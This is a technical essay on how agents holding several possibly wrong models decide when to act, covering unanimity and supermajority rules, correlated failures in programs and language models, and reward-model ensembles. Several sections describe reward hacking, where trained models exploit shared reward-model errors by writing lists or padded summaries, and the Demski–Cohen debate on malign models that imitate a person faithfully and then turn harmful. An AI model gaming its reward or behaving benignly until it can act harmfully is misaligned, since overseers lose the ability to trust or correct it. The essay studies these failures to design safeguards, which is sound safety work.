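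Learning makes this agent worse even if it averages its models instead of requiring unanimity. Before the first flip, its average probability of heads is 0.5, which is exactly right. After 10,000 flips, it is usually close to 0.4 or 0.6. Averaging protects the agent on a single flip but not over a long series, because one model predicts about 4,000 heads in 10,000 flips and the other about 6,000, so the agent expects a total near one of those figures and not near 5,000.

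### The same problem in evolutionary trees

*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) analyses this same coin to explain why biologists often get suspiciously certain results when they use Bayes' rule to choose between possible evolutionary trees. The first tree computed this way, for five species of great apes, had a posterior probability of 0.9999 based on 739 sites in their DNA. Trees that contradict each other can also each get a probability close to 1 under different assumptions.

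In the coin example, Yang and Zhu count how often both models keep a posterior probability between 1 and 99 per cent. This happens in 27.2 per cent of data sets after 1,000 flips, 8.8 per cent after 10,000 and 0.9 per cent after a million. In the limit, one model gets all the weight, and it is equally likely to be either model, although the data contain no evidence for one over the other.

An agent with two wrong models eventually favours the one closer to the truth, even if the difference is slight, but it may first become confident in the other. Suppose a coin is fair and the models put the chance of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. The first model is closer to the truth, but after 1,000 flips the second has more than 99 per cent of the weight in 14.8 per cent of data sets. The chance of this is above 1 per cent for every number of flips from 36 to 11,611. This only happens when the two models err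 in opposite directions. If they are 0.4 and 0.42, the agent comes to favour 0.42 without first becoming confident in 0.4.

The 2 and 10 per cent accident models also err in opposite directions when the true rate is 5 per cent. If they start with equal weights and the agent watches 10,000 uses, the 2 per cent model ends up with over 95 per cent of the weight in about 51 per cent of runs, and the 10 per cent model does in about 42 per cent. The agent is therefore nearly always sure of its decision, even though whether it decides to act is close to random.

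Yang and Zhu simulated DNA in which some sites change faster than others, then inferred evolutionary trees from it on the false assumption that all sites change at the same rate. In 25.0 per cent of data sets with 10,000 sites, the true tree had a posterior probability below 1 per cent. In 16.6 per cent of them, a wrong tree had a posterior probability above 99 per cent.

Some swings in the weights are harmless. Yang and Zhu also consider competing models whose predictions converge as data accumulate. For example, a balance may be accurate while one model allows it to read slightly too high and another slightly too low. The models' weights then vary at random from one data set to the next, but both models' estimates of the error are nearly zero. An agent loses nothing by dropping one of them, provided both also give the same predictions about the effects of its actions.

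Adding a fair coin to the agent's set of models would fix the coin example. Yang and Zhu discuss a similar fix for evolutionary trees, but it requires giving prior weight to a tree that biologists may not find plausible. Designers usually can't apply this kind of fix because they don't know which model is missing.

### Ways to prune the set

An agent can judge its models against each other or against the data. A *relative threshold* keeps every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the heaviest model's. The heaviest model always passes, however badly it fits, so the set is never empty. With α = 0.05, the agent drops one of the coin models at a lead of 8, as it did with the 95 per cent share. Keeping the N heaviest models also never empties the set. With N = 2, the agent keeps both coin models, but if the set also contains 0.601 and 0.602, the two models it keeps can be close neighbours.

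An *absolute test* evaluates each model on its own. For example, the agent might drop a model if the observed frequency of heads is more than four standard errors from the model's prediction. After 1,000 flips, both coin models fail this test in about 98 per cent of runs, leaving the set empty. The statistician David Cox proposed a test of this kind that treats each model in turn as the hypothesis being tested. Yang and Zhu expect it to reject every model when the models are distinct and equally wrong.

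If M is empty, every action meets the unanimity rule's condition for acting, so a program that applied the rule literally would go from refusing the bet to accepting everything. The designer has to add a rule that returns the agent to the status quo when M is empty. With that addition, an empty set is a useful warning that none of the models fits.

Alternatively, the agent can keep every model whose average log probability per observation is within some η of the best model's. For the coin models, the difference in this average is ln(1.5) × |D|/n, which shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the agent keeps both and refuses the bet. In the accident example with η = 0.02, if the true rate is 5 per cent, the agent keeps both the 2 and the 10 per cent models and doesn't act. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the 10 per cent model's average is 0.051 per use lower than the 2 per cent model's, so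 the agent drops it and acts.

This works well partly because 0.02 happens to be almost exactly the difference between the two models at the break-even rate. An action with different payoffs would need a different η. The rule also drops models too soon when there are few observations, so the agent should combine it with an ordinary cutoff and keep any model that passes either test. The drawback is that a far-fetched model within η of the best one keeps its veto no matter how much data the agent collects.

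### Can every good model drop out?

In 2021 Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, debated Cohen about what happens to such methods when no model in the set is true. They discussed a system that imitates a person, whom Demski called Sally. The system predicts what Sally would do and acts on the prediction if its top N models agree, but asks her if they disagree. The danger is *malign* models, which predict Sally accurately until some moment and then predict something harmful. If a true model of Sally is always among the top N, it will disagree at that moment, and the system will ask her instead of acting.

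Demski argued that no realistic model gets everything about Sally right. One benign model might capture her opinions about flowers, while a malign one captures her opinions about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important to her, the benign model loses weight and may fall out of the top hundred. If the same happens to the other benign models, all hundred may be malign and could go wrong together. Without a true model, the ranking can also fluctuate forever, so no N is certain to be large enough.

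Cohen replied that whatever limits realistic models should limit benign and malign ones equally. There should be a benign and a malign model that are both right about butter and wrong about flowers, and another such pair that are right about flowers and wrong about butter. The relative weight of benign and malign models would then be what matters, as it was when the truth was in the set. Demski said this was a new way of thinking about it for him and he wasn't sure what he thought yet.

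The coin example supports Demski's claim about the fluctuations. D goes up or down by 1 with equal probability at each flip, and a random walk like this reaches every value, positive and negative, infinitely often. Each model's weight therefore falls below any fixed cutoff at some point, and later recovers. Doob's inequality shows that such falls are unlikely for a true model, but it doesn't apply to either coin model because neither is true.

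Cohen also suggested that an agent with a finite lifetime could use a cutoff low enough to include whichever model is best at the end. In the coin example, keeping the eventual leader throughout 10,000 flips in 95 per cent of runs requires a cutoff of about one in 2 × 10^17. A million flips would require about one in 10^173. A cutoff that low would let in almost every model in the designer's set.

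Cohen's main reply holds up better, and in one case it can be made exact. Suppose every malign model has its own benign twin, which makes the same predictions until the malign model goes wrong and has at least a tenth of its prior weight. Until the malign model goes wrong, the data can't change the ratio of their weights, so the benign models always have at least 1/11 of the total weight, or about 9.1 per cent. An agent that keeps over 91 per cent of the weight leaves out less than 9 per cent, so it always keeps at least one benign model, however badly all the models predict Sally. An agent that keeps the top N models has no such guarantee. If a thousand malign models have equal weight and their twins each have a tenth as much, the top hundred are all malign.

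The argument requires the set to include a benign twin of each malign model. Cohen accepted that a system that doesn't search through all reasonable models may miss one of these twins. Demski raised a related worry that a hundred neural networks trained in the same way may all have the same flaw.

Cohen's reply also doesn't help when the models are wrong about what the decision depends on. In the coin example, the agent needs the 0.4 model to block the bet on heads, and the 0.6 model leads it to accept. A twin of the 0.6 model makes the same predictions, so it would lead the agent to accept the same bet. Cohen's reply is therefore a good answer for models that fit well and then turn harmful, provided the set contains their twins, but Demski's objection still applies to models that are simply wrong.

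### Can the agent notice?

After many flips of a fair coin, the observed frequency of heads is close to 0.5, so each coin model is off by about 0.1. The standard error under either model is √(0.24/n), which is 0.049 after 100 flips and 0.0155 after 1,000. After 100 flips, the gap is about 2 standard errors, and a true model would show a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. After 1,000 flips, it is about 6.5 standard errors, which a true model would practically never show.

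The agent would notice a little later than this suggests, because it kept the model that happened to fit the early flips better. After 100 flips, it has dropped the 0.4 model only if it saw at least 54 heads. In those runs it saw 56 or 57 on average, only about 0.7 standard errors from the 60 that the surviving model predicts. After 1,000 flips, the average gap has grown to about 5.5 standard errors. So for the first few hundred flips, the agent may be falsely confident without any warning from the test. If it bets on heads 400 times in this period, it loses about 40.

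An agent that checks after every flip needs a stricter test, because even if its model is true, the share of heads will eventually stray from the model's prediction by any fixed number of standard errors. One option is to compare the probability that the model gave to the whole series with the average of the probabilities given by all possible biases of the coin. The agent can return to the status quo if this average ever exceeds the model's probability a thousandfold. By Doob's inequality, the chance that this ever happens when the model is true is at most 0.1 per cent. With equal numbers of heads and tails, the 0.6 model fails the test after about 480 flips.

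These tests work for the coin because the agent sees every flip whether it bets or not. An agent that has always kept to the status quo learns nothing from them about the action. A model can also pass every test and then fail when the agent changes how often it acts. If an operator runs the overheating machine twice and then rests it, accidents happen in 1.5 per cent of uses on average. A model with a constant accident rate of 1.5 per cent matches this frequency exactly, but an agent that relies on it will stop resting the machine, which then overheats.

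Rare events take longer to detect and lead to larger losses. If the agent uses the machine because it trusts the 2 per cent model when the true rate is 5 per cent, the error takes about 350 uses to reach four standard errors. By then the agent has had about 17 accidents and lost about 420. The problem is worse with the fire. If the chance of a fire is one in a thousand per use, there is a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 uses will pass without one. With an accident rate of 1 per cent, the machine is still worth using if the chance of a fire is below about 0.03 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance is that low, the agent would need about 10,000 uses in a row without a fire.

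When the fire happens, the test correctly rejects every model, because each gave the fire zero probability. But the agent has already lost 10,000. If the first mistake also destroys the status quo, the agent has nothing to fall back on. A test of fit therefore protects the agent from losses it can survive and learn from, but not from the first occurrence of a harm it can't undo.

### Caution that depends on fit

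With a cutoff test, the agent trusts its models fully until they fail the test. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) lets trust change gradually. The agent updates the weights of its models by Bayes' rule, but values each action as if the truth might differ from every model, with a penalty for larger differences. A number λ sets the strength of this concern. When λ is near zero, the agent trusts its models, and when λ is very high, it considers little except the worst outcome.

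The agent sets λ by how well its models have done so far. Let LLR be the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability that the best-fitting distribution in a much broader class gives to the data, and the denominator is the probability that the agent's best model gives to them. After t rounds,

λ = LLR/(ct),

where c is a positive constant that the designer chooses. If the truth is in the set, LLR/t goes to zero and so does the agent's concern. If not, λ settles near the relative entropy from the truth to the closest model, divided by c.

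In Lanzani's simplest example, a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and the agent has two models, one with a 90 per cent chance of heads and the other with 40 per cent. The agent can bet 1 on heads, bet 1 on tails or stay out. The 40 per cent model is closer to the truth, so an ordinary Bayesian agent ends up betting on tails and losing 0.2 a round on average. The 90 per cent model, which the agent has learned to ignore, would have led it to bet on heads and win on average.

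For Lanzani's agent, λ settles near 0.081/c. His criterion implies that an agent that has come to rely on the 0.4 model stops betting on tails when λ exceeds ln(1.5), about 0.405. In the long run, the agent therefore stops betting if c is below 0.2 and keeps betting on tails and losing if c is above 0.2. If the coin landed heads 90 per cent of the time, the agent's concern would fade and it would bet on heads.

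Lanzani proves that for a given decision problem and any ε above zero, some c gives the agent two properties. Even if all its models are wrong, its long-run average payoff is at most ε below the most it could guarantee whatever the outcome. And if one of its models is close enough to the truth, its average is at most ε below that of the best action. In some decision problems, no rule can have both properties if its concern always grows much faster or much slower than the average LLR. If the agent's concern grows too slowly, it ends up trusting the closest model, like the Bayesian in the example. If its concern grows too fast, it ends up considering only the worst case whenever its models are imperfect.

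This is one of the few results that give a learning agent a floor without assuming that the truth is in its set, but it requires three conditions. The distribution of outcomes must depend only on the current action, which excludes the overheating machine. No model may rule out something that can happen, which excludes the fire. One model must also be closest to the truth whatever the agent does, which excludes the fair coin with models at 0.4 and 0.6, as well as bandit problems, where the agent learns only about the arm it pulls. The floor applies to the long-run average, so it allows any finite loss along the way. The constant c depends on the problem, so a designer can't choose one value that works for every problem.

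More caution doesn't always lead to better choices. Lanzani describes a buyer who doesn't realise that sellers ask more for better goods, so he doesn't expect a higher bid to get him better goods, and he bids too low. His model also fits the data poorly, which makes him more cautious. Only a bid of zero has a certain result, so caution pushes him further towards not trading at all.

The agent may also never settle on one action. Lanzani considers a central bank that chooses between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy, with models that don't account for the aggressive policy making inflation more variable. While the bank follows the conservative policy, its models fit well and it worries less that they are wrong, until it tries the aggressive policy. The models then fit badly, so the bank worries more and returns to the conservative policy. Lanzani points out that the bank has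 little reason to break this cycle, because by its own criterion the two policies become almost equally good. But if the riskier option can cause permanent damage, the agent risks that damage again every time its models have fit well for a while.

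## Does a supermajority rule help when the models may all be wrong together?

Models that are all wrong about the world can still correctly rank an action against the status quo. Suppose the true accident rate is 5 per cent and a model puts it at 10 per cent. If the action is worse than the status quo at both rates, the model still ranks the two correctly. A rule that counts approvals can therefore work without a true model, provided there is a limit on how many models rank the two wrongly.

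### Counting the models that misjudge

Suppose the agent has n models and takes an action if at least k of them predict that the action is better than the status quo. Assume that at most b of the n models are wrong about whether it is better.

- If the action is no better than the status quo, only models that misjudge it approve. It gets at most b approvals, so b + 1 approvals prove that it is better.
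- If the action is better, every model that judges correctly approves. There are at least n − b of these, so the action gets through if k is at most n − b.

A threshold k meets both conditions if b + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − b. Such a k exists if and only if n ≥ 2b + 1. With five models, for example, the agent can tolerate two that misjudge if it requires three approvals to act.

The proof holds even if the models' errors are correlated, as long as no more than b models misjudge the action. It doesn't apply, for example, when a supermajority outvotes the one true model.

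If at most f of the n models wrongly approve a bad action and at most v wrongly reject a good one, the agent can block every bad action and allow every good one by requiring k approvals, where f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − v. Unanimity (k = n) tolerates n − 1 false approvals but no false vetoes. Lowering k by one lets the agent tolerate one more false veto but one fewer false approval. A rule of four out of five tolerates three false approvals and one false veto.

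In the accident example with models at 0, 1, 2 and 10 per cent, suppose the true rate is 1 per cent. The 10 per cent model wrongly rejects the action, so for the agent to act, the rule can require at most three approvals. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the other three models wrongly approve the action, so the rule must require all four approvals to stop it. No threshold works for both rates. A supermajority rule helps only if the designer has some reason to think that a single model that rejects an action is more likely to be wrong than the models that approve it.

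### Independent errors and a shared blind spot

A designer rarely knows b, but can ask how often the number of errors will be too high. Suppose each of five models wrongly approves a bad action with probability 0.1, independently of the others. All five do so with probability

0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or once in 100,000 cases. At least four do so with probability

5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046,

or 4.6 times in 10,000. Now add a 5 per cent chance of a *shared blind spot*, a danger that all five models miss, so that they all approve. The two probabilities become

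0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 = 0.05001

and

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00046 = 0.05044.

The last column of the table gives the chance that the agent blocks a good action if each model independently has a 0.1 chance of rejecting it.

| Approvals needed | Bad action passes, independent errors | Bad action passes, with blind spot | Good action blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 41% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 5.04% | 8.1% |
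| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.86% |

If errors are independent, relaxing unanimity to four out of five lets through 46 times as many bad actions, but with the blind spot it lets through less than 1 per cent more. This is a good argument for a supermajority when shared errors dominate, because requiring the fifth approval then stops almost no extra bad actions and blocks many more good ones. Neither a supermajority nor more models would reduce the 5 per cent, because even fifty models with the same blind spot would approve the same bad actions.

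The odds are worse for an agent that searches for an action its models will approve. If the models' errors are independent, the agent can consider about 69,000 bad options before there is an even chance that all five models approve at least one. If each option has its own 5 per cent chance of falling into a blind spot the models share, it takes only 14 options to reach an even chance.

Testing can rule out only blind spots that would cause joint errors often enough to show up in the test cases. To be 95 per cent confident that five models err together at most once in 100,000 cases, a tester needs about 300,000 cases without a joint error. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at the extreme levels of reliability that life-critical software needs.

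### Programs written separately

Engineers have acted on this kind of agreement for decades. In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs from the same specification, and a system runs all of them and compares their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that turns its signals red if two programs disagree. This is a unanimity rule with a safe status quo. The paper also mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

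Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests.

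Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Programs that share a fault don't always fail on the same tests, though, and this fault caused shared failures on only eight tests.

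Programs written by people who never communicate can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that no program fails on the easier half of the inputs and that each of five programs independently fails on 20 per cent of the harder half. Each program still fails on 10 per cent of inputs overall, as in the calculation above, but all five fail together on 16 inputs in 100,000 instead of 1.

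The counting condition held in this experiment even though independence failed. On every test, at least 19 of the 27 programs were right, so a majority of all 27 would never have been wrong. Smaller groups would have done less well. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail together on about 37 tests in a million, compared with an average of 702 for a single program. Voting in threes would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600.

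Knight and Leveson warn that their result may not extend to other applications, and they don't conclude that N-version programming is useless. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they say the experiment tested one hypothesis, that the versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed on 429 tests in a million, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle that passes through three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

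Voting in groups of three programs cut the average number of failures by a factor of only three, from 387 to 131. A group of about 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 tests would account for nearly all of the remaining failures. A vote among all 48 programs would overrule that group, but a vote among three can't if two of them belong to it. The number of models therefore matters less than the size of the largest group that can share an error.

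This experiment uses a single specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43 per cent of the gain it would bring if the programs failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44 per cent. With five programs, voting raised average reliability (the share of cases in which every test came out right) from 0.88 to 0.91.

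All three experiments use fixed tests, so they measure how often separately built models fail together on inputs that nobody chose to exploit their faults. An agent that searches for an approved action may encounter these joint failures much more often.

### Reward models that approve the same mistakes

Experiments with *reward models* include this kind of search. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which responses people prefer. Developers use its scores to train a language model or to choose among many responses. Either way, the process may find responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

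Two studies in 2023 tested whether using several reward models prevents overoptimization. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models from the same pretrained network on the same data, changing only the random seed. A much larger reward model stood in for true human preferences and supplied the training labels. They compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the average minus a penalty for disagreement, and the lowest score, which is the maxmin rule applied to each response.

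When they picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, neither the lowest score nor the penalised average led to overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The plain average did lead to overoptimisation with those wrong labels. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, using the lowest score reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

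Coste and colleagues explain that using the lowest score works as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the true reward. Unanimity can tolerate n − 1 false approvals for the same reason. Their results suggest that the condition mostly held in their setting, where the models' errors came partly from random seeds and noisy labels. But their standard of truth was another neural network, so the experiment couldn't detect errors that this network shared with the five reward models.

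Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and real examples of reward hacking, and reached a less favourable conclusion. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models. They then combined these in groups of five. Groups generally did better than single models, but taking the lowest score in a group was worse overall than the other ways of combining scores. It did slightly better than averaging only for smaller models on one summarisation task.

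They also identified five reward hacks that the groups did not prevent, because all the members scored them highly. A chat assistant trained on the combined score gave about half its answers as lists, although only about 8 per cent of the responses in the human preference data were lists. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the original text. A language model trained to be factually accurate wrote short summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong.

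Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models can't prevent a hack that all of them score highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the responses far from the preference data, into a region where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. The models can then agree most closely where they have the least data.

The choice of judge also affected the results. Eisenstein and colleagues found less reward hacking when they evaluated the trained language models with a reward model that had learned from the same preference data than when they used a separate language model that had not. A designer who tests for shared errors with a judge trained on the same data may therefore miss some of them.

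These reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence of how often today's much larger models would share an error. But the mechanism doesn't depend on size. Any process that searches for high scores will tend to find the errors that all the members share, because errors that only some members make get lower combined scores.

### Language models that give the same wrong answer

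Larger language models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard, where picking wrong answers at random would give 33 per cent. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. On both leaderboards, more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong.

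This measure applies only partly to a model-set agent. The agent must judge whether an action is better than the status quo, which is a yes-or-no question, and two models that are both wrong about such a question always give the same answer. The agent needs to know how often the models are wrong about the same question, and the measure can't show this because it includes only questions both models got wrong. It does suggest that the models' wrong answers are not just random guesses.

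*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) measures this more directly by looking for questions that every model gets wrong. All 37 models in its comparison were wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, or about 1.3 per cent. If each model got half the questions wrong, independently of the others, the chance of finding even one such question would be less than one in ten million. On some of the 160, all 37 models chose the same one of the nine wrong answers. The official answers to some of these questions may be wrong, so 1.3 per cent may overstate the shared errors.

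In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. Models that were wrong about a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet on 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right.

The study's conclusion that consensus doesn't make answers more reliable holds if the system must always answer, but an agent that can keep to the status quo could answer only when all 15 models agree. It would then be wrong only when all 15 gave the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the agent would be wrong on at most 1.6 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for the best single model and 15.7 per cent for the vote. It might also leave many questions unanswered.

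This result favours unanimity over a bare majority, whereas in the calculation with a 5 per cent blind spot the two rules let through nearly the same number of bad actions. A shared error in that calculation always misled all the models, but here it often misled most of them and left a few that were right. A designer choosing a threshold therefore needs to know both how often models share an error and how many of them typically share it.

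### Does building the models differently help?

In several of these studies, training the models differently reduced shared errors but did not eliminate them. Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then measured how often a larger reward model preferred the pick to an ordinary summary. The rate was 85.3 per cent with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with five that shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent with five pretrained separately. Separate pretraining also made overoptimisation rarer in reinforcement learning, but even the separately pretrained groups approved all five reward hacks. Their models had different seeds and were trained on different samples of text, but the samples came from the same source and the models were trained on the same human preferences.

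Nogueira and colleagues found that groups of programs written by the same language model achieved less than 30 per cent of the gain that independence would bring, compared with 43 or 44 per cent across all groups. The choice of language model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

Ron and colleagues saw a smaller difference. Among pairs of programs that had each failed at least once, 65 per cent of those written by the same coding agent failed exactly the same tests, compared with 55 per cent of those written by different agents. Changing the programming language didn't remove these identical failures either.

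Kim and colleagues estimate that on the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company are 6.6 percentage points more likely to agree when both are wrong, and two with the same base architecture are 7.6 points more likely. Choosing models that differ in both respects therefore helps, but agreement stays far above the 13 per cent expected by chance. They also find that more accurate models agree more often in their errors, which is a bad sign for designers who hope that better models will solve the problem. This may be partly because the questions that good models still get wrong are the ones with the most tempting wrong answers.

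Another approach is to measure how unfamiliar the situation is, rather than treat agreement as a sign that the models know the answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses one reward model and a second network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The method subtracts the second network's prediction error, which is larger for unusual responses, from each response's score.

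They tested the method by picking the best of 512 responses to school mathematics questions. Picking by the reward model alone gave a correct response 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81.1 per cent for the corrected score. On a set of reasoning tasks unlike those used to train the second network, the figures were 1.7 per cent and 11 per cent. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response gave 22.1 per cent on those tasks. The method can catch an error that a whole group of reward models would score highly, but only if the response looks unusual. It also penalises good responses that happen to be unusual.

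Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, build this idea into the set of models itself. For each new situation, they weight the training examples by how similar they are and add up the weights to get a total e, roughly the number of relevant examples. Let P be the distribution of outcomes among those examples. The agent then considers the distributions Q that satisfy

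R(P‖Q) ≤ ln(1/α)/e,

where R is relative entropy and α is a cutoff that the designer chooses. Fewer relevant examples give a larger set, and the agent guards against the worst case in it.

Suppose 2 per cent of the relevant examples in the accident problem were accidents, and α is 0.05. With e = 1,000, the set includes accident rates up to about 3.3 per cent, which is below the break-even rate, so a maxmin agent acts. With e = 100, the set goes up to about 7.5 per cent, and with e = 1 up to about 96 per cent, so in both cases the agent keeps to the status quo. Five models trained on the same data might all estimate a rate near 2 per cent at all three values of e.

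The set can also cover an outcome that never occurred in the data. If fire is on the list of possible outcomes, even with e = 1,000 the set allows up to a 0.3 per cent chance of fire, which is enough to block the action. But the agent measures similarity using features a network has learned. If these features don't distinguish a hot machine from a cold one, data from cold machines will make the set too narrow for hot machines.

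## Does widening the set bring back the single-model veto?

Löhr and colleagues' set grows when data are scarce, and it can then block an action because of a fire that has never happened. Any set wide enough to cover errors nobody has listed is likely to include models that rule out good actions. How often those models block a good action depends on how far the designer widens the set and how large a loss the added models allow.

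### Adding every model within a given distance

Suppose a designer adds every distribution within total variation distance δ of one of the three accident models. The unanimity rule then permits the action only if δ is below the limit found earlier, 1.92/104, or about 1.85 per cent. Below that limit, the drawback of widening the set is modest, because the agent still acts and its promise now covers rates missing from the original set.

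Much less widening is enough to block the action if the list of outcomes includes the fire. In the worst model this adds, δ of the 2 per cent model's probability moves from a gain of 4 to a loss of 10,000, so the action is allowed only if δ is below 1.92/10,004, or about 0.019 per cent. The true accident rate may be only a tenth of a percentage point away from the nearest model, which would reduce the agent's average gain by about 0.1 per use. But a set wide enough to cover that error also contains a model with a one in a thousand chance of fire, which is enough to rule out the action.

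### Mixing in a share of anything

Another way to widen the set is to mix each model m with an arbitrary distribution Q:

(1 − ε)m + εQ.

The designer trusts the model up to a share ε and allows anything at all in the rest. Let g again be the margin, and let L be the most that the action can lose relative to the status quo. The lowest expected gain in the widened set is (1 − ε)g − εL, so the action survives only if

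g > εL/(1 − ε).

Mixing is only slightly more lenient, as the table shows, than adding everything within the same distance, because it takes probability from all of the model's outcomes, not just the best one.

| Worst loss allowed | Largest distance δ | Largest share ε |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.85% | 1.88% |
| 10,000 | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00019% | 0.00019% |
| unlimited | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, where losses have no limit, the veto returns in full however small ε is.

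The widened set blocks actions with small benefits first. With ε at 1 per cent and L at 10,000, the agent takes an action only if its margin is more than 101. The accident machine never gains more than 4, so the agent would leave it off even if the accident rate were zero in every model in the original set.

Limiting rewards to the range from 0 to 1, as Cohen and Hutter do, makes L finite but not necessarily small. Suppose each reward has 0.999 times the weight of the one before, and values are weighted averages of the rewards. An action that adds 0.1 to the next reward then raises the value by only 0.0001. If the status quo is worth 0.5 and Q can end all future reward, the action can lose 0.5, so ε must be below about 0.02 per cent. For an agent that looks a hundred times further ahead, the limit is about 0.0002 per cent. Almost any single step is minor compared with the whole future, so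 a far-sighted agent can tolerate very little widening.

### A set that contains every computable environment

Instead of choosing a radius, a designer can try to make the set so large that it surely contains the true environment. Cohen and Hutter offer this defence when they suggest a set of all semicomputable world-models.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that an agent inside its environment can't hold a full model of it, because the model would have to describe the agent in every detail, and that description alone would be as large as the whole agent. They contrast such an agent with a person playing a video game, who can in principle hold the entire game in his head. Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI, which weighs up all computable environments, is like the player. AIXI is not computable, so the environments it considers don't generally include one that contains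 another AIXI.

Adding more models may not help if the environment reacts to the agent's model. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, a construction crew looks at a map of the road it is about to build, then deliberately builds the road differently. No fixed map can be right, however many the mapmaker considers. Randomising can remove some such paradoxes. *Reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines equipped with the same device, let agents include one another in their sets of models, but only if the agents have unlimited processing power.

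Cohen answers the self-reference objection in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He points out that the agent can model the world outside its computer, on the condition that the computer's walls don't break. While the walls hold, this model is as true for the agent's purposes as a model of the entire world, and the agent doesn't have to fit inside the world it models.

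This is a good reply to the claim that the agent must contain itself, but the world outside the computer is still far larger than the agent and may contain other agents that are just as hard to model. If the walls break, for example because the agent's actions damage the building, the condition fails and there is no longer any reason to think the model is true.

Demski and Garrabrant also distinguish between having the right description of the world and knowing what follows from it. An agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial state of the universe but be able to work out only a few consequences. In that case the set contains the truth in some sense, but a true model can't block a dangerous action if the agent hasn't worked out that the model predicts the danger.

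A universal set is still useful for prediction when the truth is not in it. If predictors are scored by the logarithm of the probability they give to what happens, a Bayesian predictor falls behind any predictor in its set by at most the logarithm of one over that predictor's prior weight. If the weight is 1/1,024, the total shortfall is at most 10 bits, however long the series. Demski and Garrabrant note, however, that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that the truth is in the set.

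The assumption is more plausible when the set doesn't have to contain a correct model of the whole world. An imitator, for example, only needs a correct model of a person. Cohen's post argues that the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. The paper behind the post, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), assumes that the imitator's set contains the person's exact policy and does not cover sets with only an approximately correct policy.

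Even when a large set contains the truth, the agent may have to ask for help very often. A commenter on the post described a bad case in which an imitator has N equally likely hypotheses about the person it imitates. On most decisions, the right action would be catastrophic according to one false hypothesis. On one decision, an action is right according to every false hypothesis but catastrophic according to the true one. The imitator can't tell this decision from the others, so it has to ask every time, and the number of questions can grow in proportion to N. Cohen agreed, and said that the bound he could prove was even worse. But he doubted that the early stages of learning would look like this, because most false hypotheses would also predict ordinary observations incorrectly and soon lose weight.

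### The model that protects also blocks

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem relies on a model that matches the true environment except that every reward is zero after some unprecedented event E. This model is false whenever the true environment would still give nonzero rewards after E. The theorem works by giving this model a veto, even though far-fetched models of this kind make an agent refuse good actions.

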